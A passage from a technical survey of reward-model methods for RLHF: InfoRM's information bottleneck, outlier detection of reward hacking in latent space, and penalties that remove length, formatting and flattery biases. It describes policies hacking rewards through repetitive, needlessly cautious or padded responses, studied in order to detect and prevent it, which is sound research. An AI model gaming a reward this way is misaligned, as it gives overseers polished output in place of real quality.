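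The noise is essential. A vector of exact real numbers could encode an entire text in its decimal places, however few coordinates it had. Noise blurs nearby values together, so the model can preserve a distinction only by moving the means apart or shrinking the variances. The loss charges for both:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)].

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of that response's latent vector lies from a fixed prior, a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. One coordinate contributes

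½ (m² + v − 1 − ln v).

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every text holds no information about the text and adds nothing to the penalty. If its mean is instead 0.71 for long responses and −0.71 for short ones, with a variance of 0.5 in both cases, it adds 0.35 nats, or about half a bit.

### Why the penalty bounds the information

Let p(s | t) be the distribution of the latent vector for a particular text t, and p(s) its distribution over all texts together. The mutual information I(T; S) is the average KL divergence between the two. Computing p(s) would mean averaging over every possible text, so the method puts the prior q(s) in its place. To see what this changes, split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

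log [p(s | t) / q(s)] = log [p(s | t) / p(s)] + log [p(s) / q(s)].

Averaging over texts and latent vectors gives

average penalty = I(T; S) + KL(p(s) ‖ q(s)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information, and lowering it limits how much information the vector can hold. The other half of the objective is the preference loss. H(L) minus this loss is a lower bound on the information that the two latent vectors carry about the label, so reducing the loss raises that bound.

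Miao and colleagues start from a slightly different quantity, I(T; S | L), which counts only the information that remains once the label is known. By the chain rule,

I(T; S) = I(S; L) + I(T; S | L).

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, so the conditional and unconditional terms differ by at most one bit. The derivation replaces the conditional term with the larger unconditional one, so the final loss penalises useful and useless information alike, and only the preference loss distinguishes between them.

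InfoRM still gives each response a single score, without separating it into prompt-free and prompt-related parts. It instead splits the information in the text into a part that the latent vector keeps and a part that it discards. This split has no built-in connection to the prompt. The encoder reads the prompt and response together, so it can use one bit to store either whether the response has the requested length or whether the response is long. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the first over the second.

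### Which attributes survive

Alemi and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that requires the user to name the aspects of the input to ignore. Their method finds irrelevant aspects automatically, which is convenient when nobody knows what the spurious attributes are. But spurious attributes are a problem because they predict the training labels, so the method may not treat them as irrelevant.

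In the earlier example dataset, length carries 0.28 bits about the label because the longer response wins 80% of the time. If the model stores length in the coordinate described above, the penalty is 0.35 per response before weighting by β. With β = 0.1, the value that Miao and colleagues recommend, this adds 0.07 to the loss for a pair. Reading the reward from that coordinate lowers the preference loss by 0.13, from 0.69 to 0.56. Storing length therefore lowers the total loss, even though the coordinate is noisy.

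A more general rule follows from a sharper form of the data processing inequality. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has a certain attribute, and that response wins a share a of the time. The latent vectors can then carry at most (2a − 1)² times as much information about the label as they hold about the attribute, and a small amount of stored information comes arbitrarily close to this limit. If nothing else predicts the label, storing the attribute reduces the total loss only when

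β < (2a − 1)².

| How often the attribute agrees with the label | Largest β at which storing it pays |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

The bottleneck removes weak predictors first, whether or not they are spurious. At β = 0.1, it discards attributes that agree with the label less than about 66% of the time. Raising β to 0.2 would discard a valid sign of quality that agrees with the label in 70% of pairs, while keeping the preference for length.

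Real texts have many attributes, and the value of storing one depends on what it adds to the others. If the model can already predict most labels from the content of the responses, length adds little and a bottleneck may discard it. This case favours InfoRM, but it requires the spurious attribute to be mostly redundant in the training data, and a developer cannot tell from the loss whether it is.

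As evidence that InfoRM filters out length, Miao and colleagues show that policies trained on its rewards write much shorter responses than policies trained on ordinary rewards. This is consistent with a weaker preference for length, but it doesn't measure how much information about length the latent vector contains. In their later work, adding a penalty during PPO shortened the responses further without changing the reward model or its latent vectors, so shorter responses can have other causes. Li and colleagues, who compared their method with InfoRM, directly penalise information about a named attribute.

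### Distance as a sign of reward hacking

The latent vectors can also help detect reward hacking. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared responses written before and after PPO. They asked GPT-4 to mark a response as reward hacking if it was highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In InfoRM's latent space, the marked responses lay far from those of the starting policy, while other responses stayed close. The pattern appeared with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 15 datasets. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking.

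They measure how far a response lies from the starting policy's responses by the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's latent vectors. The formula counts each direction in units of its usual spread. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and another, uncorrelated with it, has 0.5, a shift of 2 counts as 1 in the first and as 4 in the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance would treat the shifts as equal, and in their comparison it did not separate hacked responses clearly from the rest.

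The distance has two applications. The first is a penalty during PPO, called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), which changes the policy's objective to

reward − γ · D(s).

The usual KL penalty limits changes to every token's probability, while IBL allows the wording to change freely as long as the latent vector stays near familiar ones. Miao and colleagues got the best results with γ = 0.1.

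The second is a warning measure, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). If the starting policy's vectors followed a multivariate normal distribution, D² would follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates. Comparing D² with that distribution gives each response a p-value, and MOP is the share of responses with p below 0.01. With 128 coordinates, a typical distance is about 11.3 and the cut-off is about 13.0. MOP replaced the 2024 paper's measure, which clustered the responses and added up the clusters' distances from the starting policy.

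The p-values are less exact than they look. Before the test, Miao and colleagues apply a further mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more, and they filter the starting policy's vectors to bring their distribution closer to normal. Removing extreme vectors narrows the reference distribution, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may fall outside it. A large distance also shows only that a response is unusual, and a policy that had learned to write far better answers might produce outliers too.

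Still, MOP was useful as a stopping rule. In experiments with Llama2, stopping PPO on an ordinary reward when MOP indicated a problem gave better responses, as judged by GPT-4, than running it with a KL penalty. That comparison is more informative than the low MOP of policies trained with IBL, because IBL directly penalises the distance MOP is based on.

### The argument for the IBL penalty

Miao and colleagues also derive IBL from pessimistic reinforcement learning, which optimises the worst reward consistent with the data. They assume that the true reward is a linear function wᵀh of the latent features h, and that w lies in an ellipsoid around its estimate ŵ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any such w can give to a response is

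ŵᵀh − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. Measuring h from the starting policy's mean instead of from zero turns the second term into the Mahalanobis distance.

The derivation also assumes that the responses in the preference data come from the starting policy, but in the experiments they came from Anthropic's existing datasets. The experiments also computed the reward with a neural network rather than a linear function. One step in the derivation replaces the worst average reward with the average of each response's worst reward. This lets w differ between responses and makes the objective more pessimistic than the original problem requires. The result explains why the penalty is plausible, but the stated equivalence doesn't hold for InfoRM as built.

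In the linear case, if the reward has a standard deviation of τ among the starting policy's responses, moving one standard deviation further in the direction of higher reward raises the reward by τ and the penalty by at most γ. With γ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty however far the policy has already moved. The penalty can then discourage only movement in directions that bring little reward, so IBL will only slightly slow a policy that exploits an error along the reward direction itself.

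### Results with PPO

The 2024 experiments began with a simulation in the style of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Ordinary reward models again led to reward hacking during PPO, whereas with InfoRM the learned and gold rewards both kept rising, even after Miao and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the training labels. InfoRM also performed better when PPO used prompts from a different dataset. The result with flipped labels is good evidence that InfoRM resists random errors, but a model cannot learn random errors as a general rule, whereas it can learn a preference for length.

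The 2025 experiments used reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and PPO ran on prompts from both. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the method named first; the rest are ties. "KL" marks PPO on the ordinary reward with the usual KL penalty.

| Language model | InfoRM vs ordinary, helpful | InfoRM vs ordinary with KL, helpful | InfoRM vs ordinary with KL, harmless | InfoRM with IBL vs ordinary with KL, harmless |
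|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 58.5–13.9 | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5–8.6 | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1–13.4 | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |
| Llama3 8B | 40.5–20.1 | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |

InfoRM clearly beats an ordinary reward without a KL penalty, including on two datasets not used in training, but it does not always beat one with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, the ordinary reward with KL beats InfoRM for Qwen2.5 and narrowly for Llama3, and the same happens on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate safety dataset. InfoRM wins these comparisons for all four models only when combined with IBL. The bottleneck alone therefore does not prevent all reward hacking, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge for harmlessness prompts.

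The KL penalty seems to make responses more harmless but less helpful. For Llama3, adding it to the ordinary reward made the policy do worse in head-to-head comparisons on helpfulness prompts and much better on harmlessness prompts. IBL appears to avoid most of the loss in helpfulness. When both policies used InfoRM's reward, IBL won 51–62% of comparisons on helpfulness to the KL penalty's 13–17%. Its lead on harmlessness was smaller, at 30–33% to 24–28%.

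IBL matters less when hacking is rarer. In a run with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM without it by only 26.3% to 24.0% on helpfulness and 28.5% to 19.8% on harmlessness.

GPT-4 made all these judgements and also decided which responses counted as hacking. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so a difference as small as the one between 25.1% and 27.3% may be due to chance, though the large differences on helpfulness are much less likely to be.

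### Accuracy on other benchmarks

Miao and colleagues also compared the reward models directly on fixed responses. The table shows the change in accuracy from an ordinary reward model to InfoRM, in percentage points.

| Test set | Llama2 7B | Llama3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful (as in training) | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Anthropic-Harmless (as in training) | +0.4 | +2.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
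| RewardBench | +3.8 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.2 | +1.4 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| HelpSteer | +2.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Accuracy rises in all 16 comparisons on data unlike the training data, but barely changes on data like it, except for one gain of 2.4 points. We would expect this if the bottleneck discarded details useful only for the training set. But the gains are modest, and they are smallest on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and avoid favouring attractive style. If InfoRM mainly removed stylistic preferences, its gains should be largest there.

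### Does compression explain generalisation?

Researchers have disputed the link between compression and generalisation for years. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued that ordinary training compresses a neural network's internal representations by itself, and that this helps to explain why deep learning generalises. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that these results were specific to the networks studied. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) summarises the exchange. The objection does not apply to InfoRM, because its loss forces compression. But this does not explain why forced compression should improve accuracy on new data.

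Both InfoRM papers offer a bound on the generalisation error, the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training set. In slightly simplified notation, it reads

error ≤ η^(k/2) · √((2b²/n) · log I(T; S)) ≤ η^(k/2) · √((2b²/n) · log |S|).

Here n is the number of training examples, k the number of layers that lose information, η a constant below 1, and |S| the number of values the latent vector can take. The bound assumes that the loss has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread b.

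The bound as printed cannot be right in general. If I(T; S) equals 1, its logarithm is zero and the bound implies zero error. If I(T; S) is below 1, the bound contains the square root of a negative number. The first logarithm is probably a mistake, since the standard inequality is I(T; S) ≤ log |S|. Separately, InfoRM's latent vector has continuous coordinates, so |S| is infinite and the outer bound, on the right-hand side, places no limit on the error.

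Correcting the formula would leave a deeper problem. An encoder could memorise the training set and store one bit per response, "chosen" or "rejected". That bit would predict every training label and hold no information about the text beyond the label, so the encoder would achieve the best possible value of the objective from which InfoRM starts. It could still be useless on new responses, because the bottleneck limits how much the vector holds about a text but not how arbitrarily the encoder decides what to store.

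Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound that accounts for this. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their generalisation error is at most about

√((I(T; S | L) + I(encoder; training set) + 1) / n).

The second term measures how much the encoder's weights depend on the particular training set. For the memorising encoder, the first term is zero and the second is huge. If the encoder comes from separate data and stays fixed, the second term disappears and compression alone is enough. InfoRM trains its encoder on the same preference pairs as the rest of the reward model, so the second term still applies. Starting from a pretrained language model and passing over the pairs only once probably limits memorisation, but InfoRM's loss contains no term for it.

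Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. In their experiments, estimates of the terms in the bound predicted the generalisation error well across a range of networks. Their theorem supports the idea behind InfoRM, but it assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. New kinds of prompts violate this assumption, and so does PPO, which changes the distribution of responses with every update.

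## Removing named attributes such as length, format and flattery

An information bottleneck discards information that predicts the labels weakly, so it may keep a spurious attribute that predicts them well, such as length. In other methods, the developer names the attribute in advance and then tries to remove it from the reward. Many of these attributes are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, uses counts of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text.

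### A length head to throw away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads, which read the same final hidden state. One head produces a quality score q and the other a length score ℓ. Their sum enters the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses the gap

[q(chosen) + ℓ(chosen)] − [q(rejected) + ℓ(rejected)].

This loss doesn't determine which head does what, so ODIN adds a second one,

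|correlation of q with length| − (correlation of ℓ with length).

The length term is lowest when ℓ correlates perfectly with length and q has no linear correlation with length. A third term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on q alone.

On a dataset of human-ranked conversations, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.451 to −0.03, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs whose chosen response was longer, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs whose rejected response was longer. At similar average response lengths, GPT-4 also rated policies trained on q higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward, even when the ordinary runs included a tuned length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar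 length also preferred ODIN's.

ODIN's quality head prefers the longer response more often than the annotators do, which is puzzling because its scores don't correlate with length. The annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the accuracies, this implies that the quality head scores the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model.

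One possible explanation is that ODIN measures correlation across responses to different prompts, where the free offset c(x) can hide a preference for longer responses. Suppose one prompt has responses of 50 and 100 words and another has responses of 500 and 550. In both pairs, the shorter response scores 1 and the longer one 2, so the correlation between score and length is 0.11. Lowering both scores on the second prompt by 0.11 brings the correlation to zero, but the longer response still scores one point higher in each pair, and the preference loss is unchanged. It is unclear how far this happened in ODIN, but its penalty allows it. A penalty on differences within pairs would prevent it, because the offsets cancel.

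### From correlation to mutual information

A correlation penalty also misses nonlinear dependence. If a reward model favoured medium-length responses over both short and long ones, the correlation could be zero although length strongly affected the score. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, therefore use mutual information. Their method, DIR (debiasing via information optimisation for reward models), has the objective

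maximise I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; attribute).

Here "preference" means the reward model's predicted preference, and λ sets how strongly training discourages dependence on the attribute. DIR replaces each of these quantities with a computable bound.

The first is the Barber–Agakov lower bound from the worked example at the start, which is the label's entropy minus the Bradley–Terry loss. It holds because replacing the true probabilities with the reward model's cannot raise the average log-probability of the labels. Ordinary training already raises this bound, so the first half of the objective doesn't change training.

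The second term needs an upper bound, since pushing down a lower bound would not limit the information itself. DIR applies it to the hidden states, which by the data processing inequality also covers the preference. It doesn't try to recover a response's exact length from them. The attribute b records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and a small two-layer classifier q predicts b from the difference D between the two hidden states. DIR then estimates

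average of log q(b | D) − average of log q(b′ | D),

where b′ is the attribute of a randomly drawn pair. If D reveals nothing about b, the classifier does equally well on real and random attributes, and the estimate is zero.

This is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound from *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020). With the true probabilities p in place of q, it follows from the concavity of the logarithm. Mutual information is the average of log p(b | D) minus the average of log p(b). Since p(b) is the average of p(b | D) over all D, log p(b) is at least the average of log p(b | D) over all D. Subtracting that average instead of log p(b) therefore gives a result at least as large as the mutual information.

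For example, suppose b is 1 in half the pairs, and the classifier is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80% probability to its guess. The first average is −0.72 bits and the second is −1.32 bits, so the estimate is 0.60 bits. If the guess contains everything that D reveals about b, the true mutual information is 0.28 bits, less than half the estimate, so the bound holds.

For each batch, DIR first updates the classifier to predict the attribute, then updates the reward model to lower the preference loss plus λ times the estimate. This takes about a third more training time than ordinary reward modelling. (The published loss has a stray minus sign that would reward dependence on the attribute, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

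### When the upper bound fails

The proof requires the true probabilities, but DIR has only a classifier's approximation, q. Li and colleagues present the bound as valid for any such approximation, but Cheng and colleagues state that with a learned q the estimate "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. Their theorem shows that the bound still holds if the joint distribution of D and b implied by the classifier is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the true joint distribution as to one in which D and b are independent.

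A classifier that has learned nothing violates it. If the classifier always predicts the overall frequency of b, both averages are the same and the estimate is zero, however much D reveals about length. The reward model can lower the penalty by removing the information or by storing it in a form the classifier can't detect. DIR retrains the classifier on every batch, at a learning rate 500 times the reward model's, which makes the information harder to hide. Freezing the finished reward model and training a new, larger classifier on its hidden states would be a more direct check.

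Reducing length to a yes-or-no attribute also loses part of the advantage over correlation. A reward model could score slightly longer and slightly shorter responses the same and still give higher rewards to responses that are ten times as long. Such a preference shows up only weakly in b.

### DIR's results on length

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80,000 preference pairs and scored the responses in RM-Bench. The correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for the ordinary model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. A linear fit on length therefore explains 22% of the variance in DIR's scores, compared with 28% for the ordinary model. This is a modest reduction, given that DIR's stated aim is to eliminate the dependence. The correlation also mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses, so it is an imperfect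 measure of the preference that DIR penalises.

The chosen texts in the training data averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained with the ordinary loss learns "longer is better" even when the data contain no such preference. But a few very long rejected responses could produce these averages even if the longer response was chosen in most pairs.

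They then trained policies with PPO and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. In the table, ALBM penalises the correlation between reward and length, and Skywork is a released reward model trained with the ordinary loss. The figures are percentages for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Reward used for PPO | Average of nine | TriviaQA | Average of the other eight |
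|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.83 | 32.64 | 66.60 |
| Skywork | 63.31 | 49.01 | 65.10 |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 52.09 | 65.40 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 30.56 | 66.83 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 55.86 | 67.49 |

DIR has the highest average, but about three quarters of its gain over the starting policy comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy so many new facts. It probably changed the answers to a form that the scoring accepts. The Skywork reward produced most of the same jump. On the other eight benchmarks, DIR gains 0.9 points over the starting policy and leads InfoRM by 0.7. Reading comprehension on RACE fell from 66.5% to 62.0%.

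A second policy, which had no earlier preference training, gives better evidence. DIR raised its average score from 55.68% to 59.25%, compared with 56.94% for the Skywork reward. TriviaQA contributed only about an eighth of DIR's gain. DIR also had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval for both policies. With the Llama policy it scored 19.7%, against 13.2% for Skywork and 11.0% for InfoRM.

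Adding DIR's penalty to DPO also helped, though less than reported. For the second policy, the paper reports that the average rose from 53.28% to 60.12%, but the nine scores used for the 60.12% figure average 56.3%.

### Bold text, lists and planted flattery

Li and colleagues deliberately biased a set of 71,600 preference pairs towards formatting. They added pairs, about 2% of the data, in which a response with bold text or a list beat an unformatted one for no good reason. The table shows how often each reward model prefers the formatted response (50% is ideal) and its accuracy on RewardBench.

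| | Ordinary | Planted pairs removed | Correlation penalty | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bold text | 89.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Prefers lists | 92.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Chat | 98.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| Chat Hard | 71.4 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Safety | 83.1 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| Reasoning | 85.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 92.2 |

DIR and the correlation penalty each almost eliminate both preferences, as one would expect for attributes that are either present or absent, where there is little nonlinear dependence to find. DIR's advantage is in RewardBench accuracy, which is 6.5 to 8.7 points higher than the ordinary model's in three categories, though 5.3 points lower in Chat.

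The second column makes these differences hard to interpret. Leaving out 2% of the data, all of it misleading, lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every category. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering harms the reward model. It could equally mean that results vary by several points between training runs, in which case part of DIR's gain may be chance. The table has no repeated runs, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

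To test for flattery bias, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of some responses. In the harshest version, 80% of the training pairs contained this phrase, and it came before the chosen response 70% of the time. At test time, they added it to rejected responses only. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on unmodified pairs to 79.7%, InfoRM's from 86.4% to 84.0%, and DIR's from 87.2% to 86.2%. InfoRM's general bottleneck therefore removed much of this bias without being told what it was, and DIR's targeted penalty removed more.

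When DIR was trained on data in which the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses, its accuracy rose from 86.2% to 90.3% if the phrase appeared in the rejected test responses. Accuracy would not have changed if the reward were independent of the phrase. DIR had apparently learned to penalise the phrase, which helps in this test but would hurt whenever the user is right.

### Several attributes at once

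Removing one attribute's influence on the reward may lead a policy to exploit others instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines this risk for reward models that rely on several correlated attributes, each of which is some evidence of quality. For example, if longer answers no longer raise the reward, the policy may use more lists or a more confident tone.

PRISM, the method of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treats several attributes together. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates properties such as flattery from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is

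−log σ(reward gap − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between reward and each attribute).

K measures how similar the two responses are in these attributes. It is 1 if they match exactly and approaches 0 as they differ more. Pairs with similar attributes therefore need a slightly larger reward gap to reach the same loss, which gives them more influence on training. This is sensible, since the model can't learn to rely on the attributes from such pairs. But K is the same whether the longer or shorter response was preferred, so it doesn't directly oppose a length preference. With λ₁ at most 0.1, it also raises a pair's effect on the weights by no more than about a tenth. The correlation term probably accounts for most of PRISM's effect on the attributes.

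PRISM scores 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench it scores 71.0%, just above the 70.1% of the best model it was compared with. Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards on RM-Bench barely correlate with length, tone or flattery.

PRISM still favours elaborate responses on RM-Bench. The benchmark gives the more elaborate style to the correct response in its Easy pairs and to the wrong response in its Hard pairs. PRISM is right on 90.6% of the Easy pairs and 46.9% of the Hard ones, whereas a reward that ignored style would do about equally well on both. Like ODIN, PRISM measures correlation across prompts, and that correlation can reach zero while the reward still scores the more elaborate response higher within pairs.

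### Editing a finished reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the reward model's hidden states alone and change only the weights w that turn the last one into a score. For each attribute, they estimate the direction C in which hidden states tend to move as the attribute increases, then subtract part of w along it:

new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

The covariance between the score and the measured attribute is multiplied by 1 − λ, so setting λ = 1 makes it zero on the data used to estimate C. To find the attributes in the hidden states, the method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a few active coordinates. The method ties chosen coordinates to attributes such as length, confidence and flattery, using responses rewritten to have more or less of each.

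BiasReducer sets the strength of each edit, λ, to change the scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. To choose which attributes to edit for a new dataset, it ranks them by how strongly they vary with the reward and how much the edit would change the scores, then applies the top few edits. This ranking needs responses but no preference labels.

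The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. RRM here means further training on artificial pairs.

| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points are large for an edit to a single layer. But these tests target bias, and at least the first two concentrate on cases where the wrong response has the preferred style, so any weakening of that preference helps. They can't measure how much the edit reduces accuracy when style and quality agree. Only the limit on held-out accuracy controls that loss.

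The policy experiments are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an original and an edited reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the responses. Average length rose from 274 words to 331 with the original reward but only to 285 with the edited one. Quality was rated 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. A Llama policy also wrote shorter responses with the edited reward, at nearly the same quality (4.02 and 4.01).

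### When longer answers really are better

All these methods are based on the assumption that the reward should not depend on the named attribute. But suppose users ask questions with several parts, and complete answers tend to be longer, so that the better answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A perfect reward model then picks the longer answer 80% of the time, and its preference has 0.28 bits of mutual information with length. To bring this to zero, a model must pick the longer answer in exactly half the pairs, which means getting at least 30% of all pairs wrong.

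| Reward model | Accuracy | Bits shared with length | Bits shared with length, given which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 80% | 1 | 0.72 |
| Best possible with no dependence on length | 70% | 0 | 0.12 |

Requiring zero mutual information with length rules out the perfect model and gives lower accuracy than a model that looks only at length. The last column shows a better target. Among pairs where the first answer is better, the preference should not depend on whether that answer is longer. The perfect model meets this condition. The length-only model fails it badly, and the model with no overall dependence on length also fails it, because it penalises long answers even when they are better. Fairness research calls the corresponding criterion equalised odds. Applying it requires knowing which answer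 is better, which nobody can observe directly.

Experiments also show the loss of valid signal. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Yuyan Bu and colleagues (2025) on two remedies, balancing the training data by length and using separate heads as in ODIN. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found length biases in every reward model they tested, but not always towards longer answers. Attempts to correct the usual bias can reverse it, so that a reward model prefers concise wrong answers to correct ones.

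DIR shows the trade-off when the penalty weight λ rises from 1 to 10. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs increases from 47.9% to 64.4%, but on Easy pairs it drops from 88.9% to 74.9%. On Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, it falls from 73.6% to 71.3%. The average of the three levels hardly moves, from 70.1% to 70.2%, while RewardBench accuracy falls sharply.

Defenders of these methods reply that the penalty competes with the preference loss, and that developers can stop well short of making the reward independent of the attribute. Li and colleagues chose λ = 1 because it gave the highest RewardBench accuracy, and much of the correlation with length remained. BiasReducer's accuracy limit serves the same purpose. This answers the objection to the extent that the held-out pairs used to measure accuracy resemble the intended use. If those pairs share the training data's bias,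 they will make a harmful preference look valuable.

A stronger reply is that optimisation can break the link between length and quality. Longer responses may be better when people or models write them naturally, but a policy can add words without adding content. Once it does, the 80% agreement no longer holds, and a reward that relied on it becomes easy to exploit. On this view, losing some accuracy on natural pairs is worthwhile if the reward holds up under PPO, and ODIN's better policies at equal length support this. Still, a reward model that recognises complete answers doesn't need to rely on length, and a length penalty that also weakens its preference for completeness removes some of the protection against exploitation that the penalty was meant to provide.

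For some attributes, such as a person's social group, making the reward independent is itself the goal. A developer may want the reward not to vary with the group even if the annotators' choices did. *GUARD*, for example, uses adversarial training to minimise the mutual information between rewards and sensitive categories.

DIR also has a defence that its authors don't offer. Its stated objective would penalise the perfect model, but its algorithm doesn't do quite what the objective describes. The classifier always receives the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's, so it tests whether the model's reaction to a winning response reveals that the winner was longer. If the reward gap is 3 in every pair, it reveals nothing, however often the longer response wins. If the model looks only at length, the gap is positive when the winner is longer and negative when it is shorter,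 and the classifier can read this off. The algorithm therefore limits dependence on length given the annotator's label, which is the better target with the label standing in for quality. (It is still stricter than necessary, since it penalises length information in the hidden states even where the score makes no use of it.)

The substitute is only as good as the labels. If annotators consistently prefer the longer of two equally good answers, a model that reproduces their choices perfectly can have the same gap in every pair and so show no dependence on length. If the longer response wins every pair, b never varies, so the classifier has nothing to learn and the penalty is zero.

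## Separating the prompt's intent from artefacts with latent variables

Penalising length or flattery works only if the developer knows in advance which attributes will cause trouble. Three methods published in 2026 do not require this knowledge. They infer latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, and are designed to make the reward depend only on the ones that should matter.

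### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a response that addresses its prompt should reveal what the prompt was. Its method, CARP, assumes that a response reflects both the prompt's intent and artefacts unrelated to the prompt, such as wordiness.

CARP first passes the response through Llama-3-8B and a sparse autoencoder, which describes it by 192 active features out of about 131,000. Call this list of features u. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's embedding x, the vector that Llama-3-8B computes for the prompt in its 14th layer. The score is the squared error of this prediction,

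S(x, u) = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where L and b are the decoder's learned weights. A low score means that the response reveals the prompt well.

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from the original dataset and three from large language models. The four responses answer the same request but differ in style, so stylistic features should be of little help in predicting the prompt.

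### The score as pointwise mutual information

Lu and colleagues don't derive the score from information theory, but the link is short. Suppose the decoder's errors are normally distributed and independent, with the same variance v in each of the embedding's n coordinates. Then

−log p(x | u) = S(x, u) / (2v) + (n/2) log(2πv).

The last term is a constant, so a low error means that the prompt is probable given the response. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this probability with the prompt's probability before anyone has seen the response:

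PMI(x; u) = log p(x | u) − log p(x) = log p(u | x) − log p(u).

Its average over all prompts and responses is the mutual information. For two responses to the same prompt, log p(x) cancels, and

PMI(x; u₁) − PMI(x; u₂) = [S(x, u₂) − S(x, u₁)] / (2v).

The second form of PMI shows why the score might remove artefacts: it measures how much more likely the response is after this prompt than in general. A flattering opening that is equally common after all prompts raises both probabilities by the same factor, so its effect cancels. Mao and colleagues' split also subtracts what is not specific to the prompt, but it subtracts it from a reward. PMI does not measure quality, so a response that merely repeated the question would have a very high PMI.

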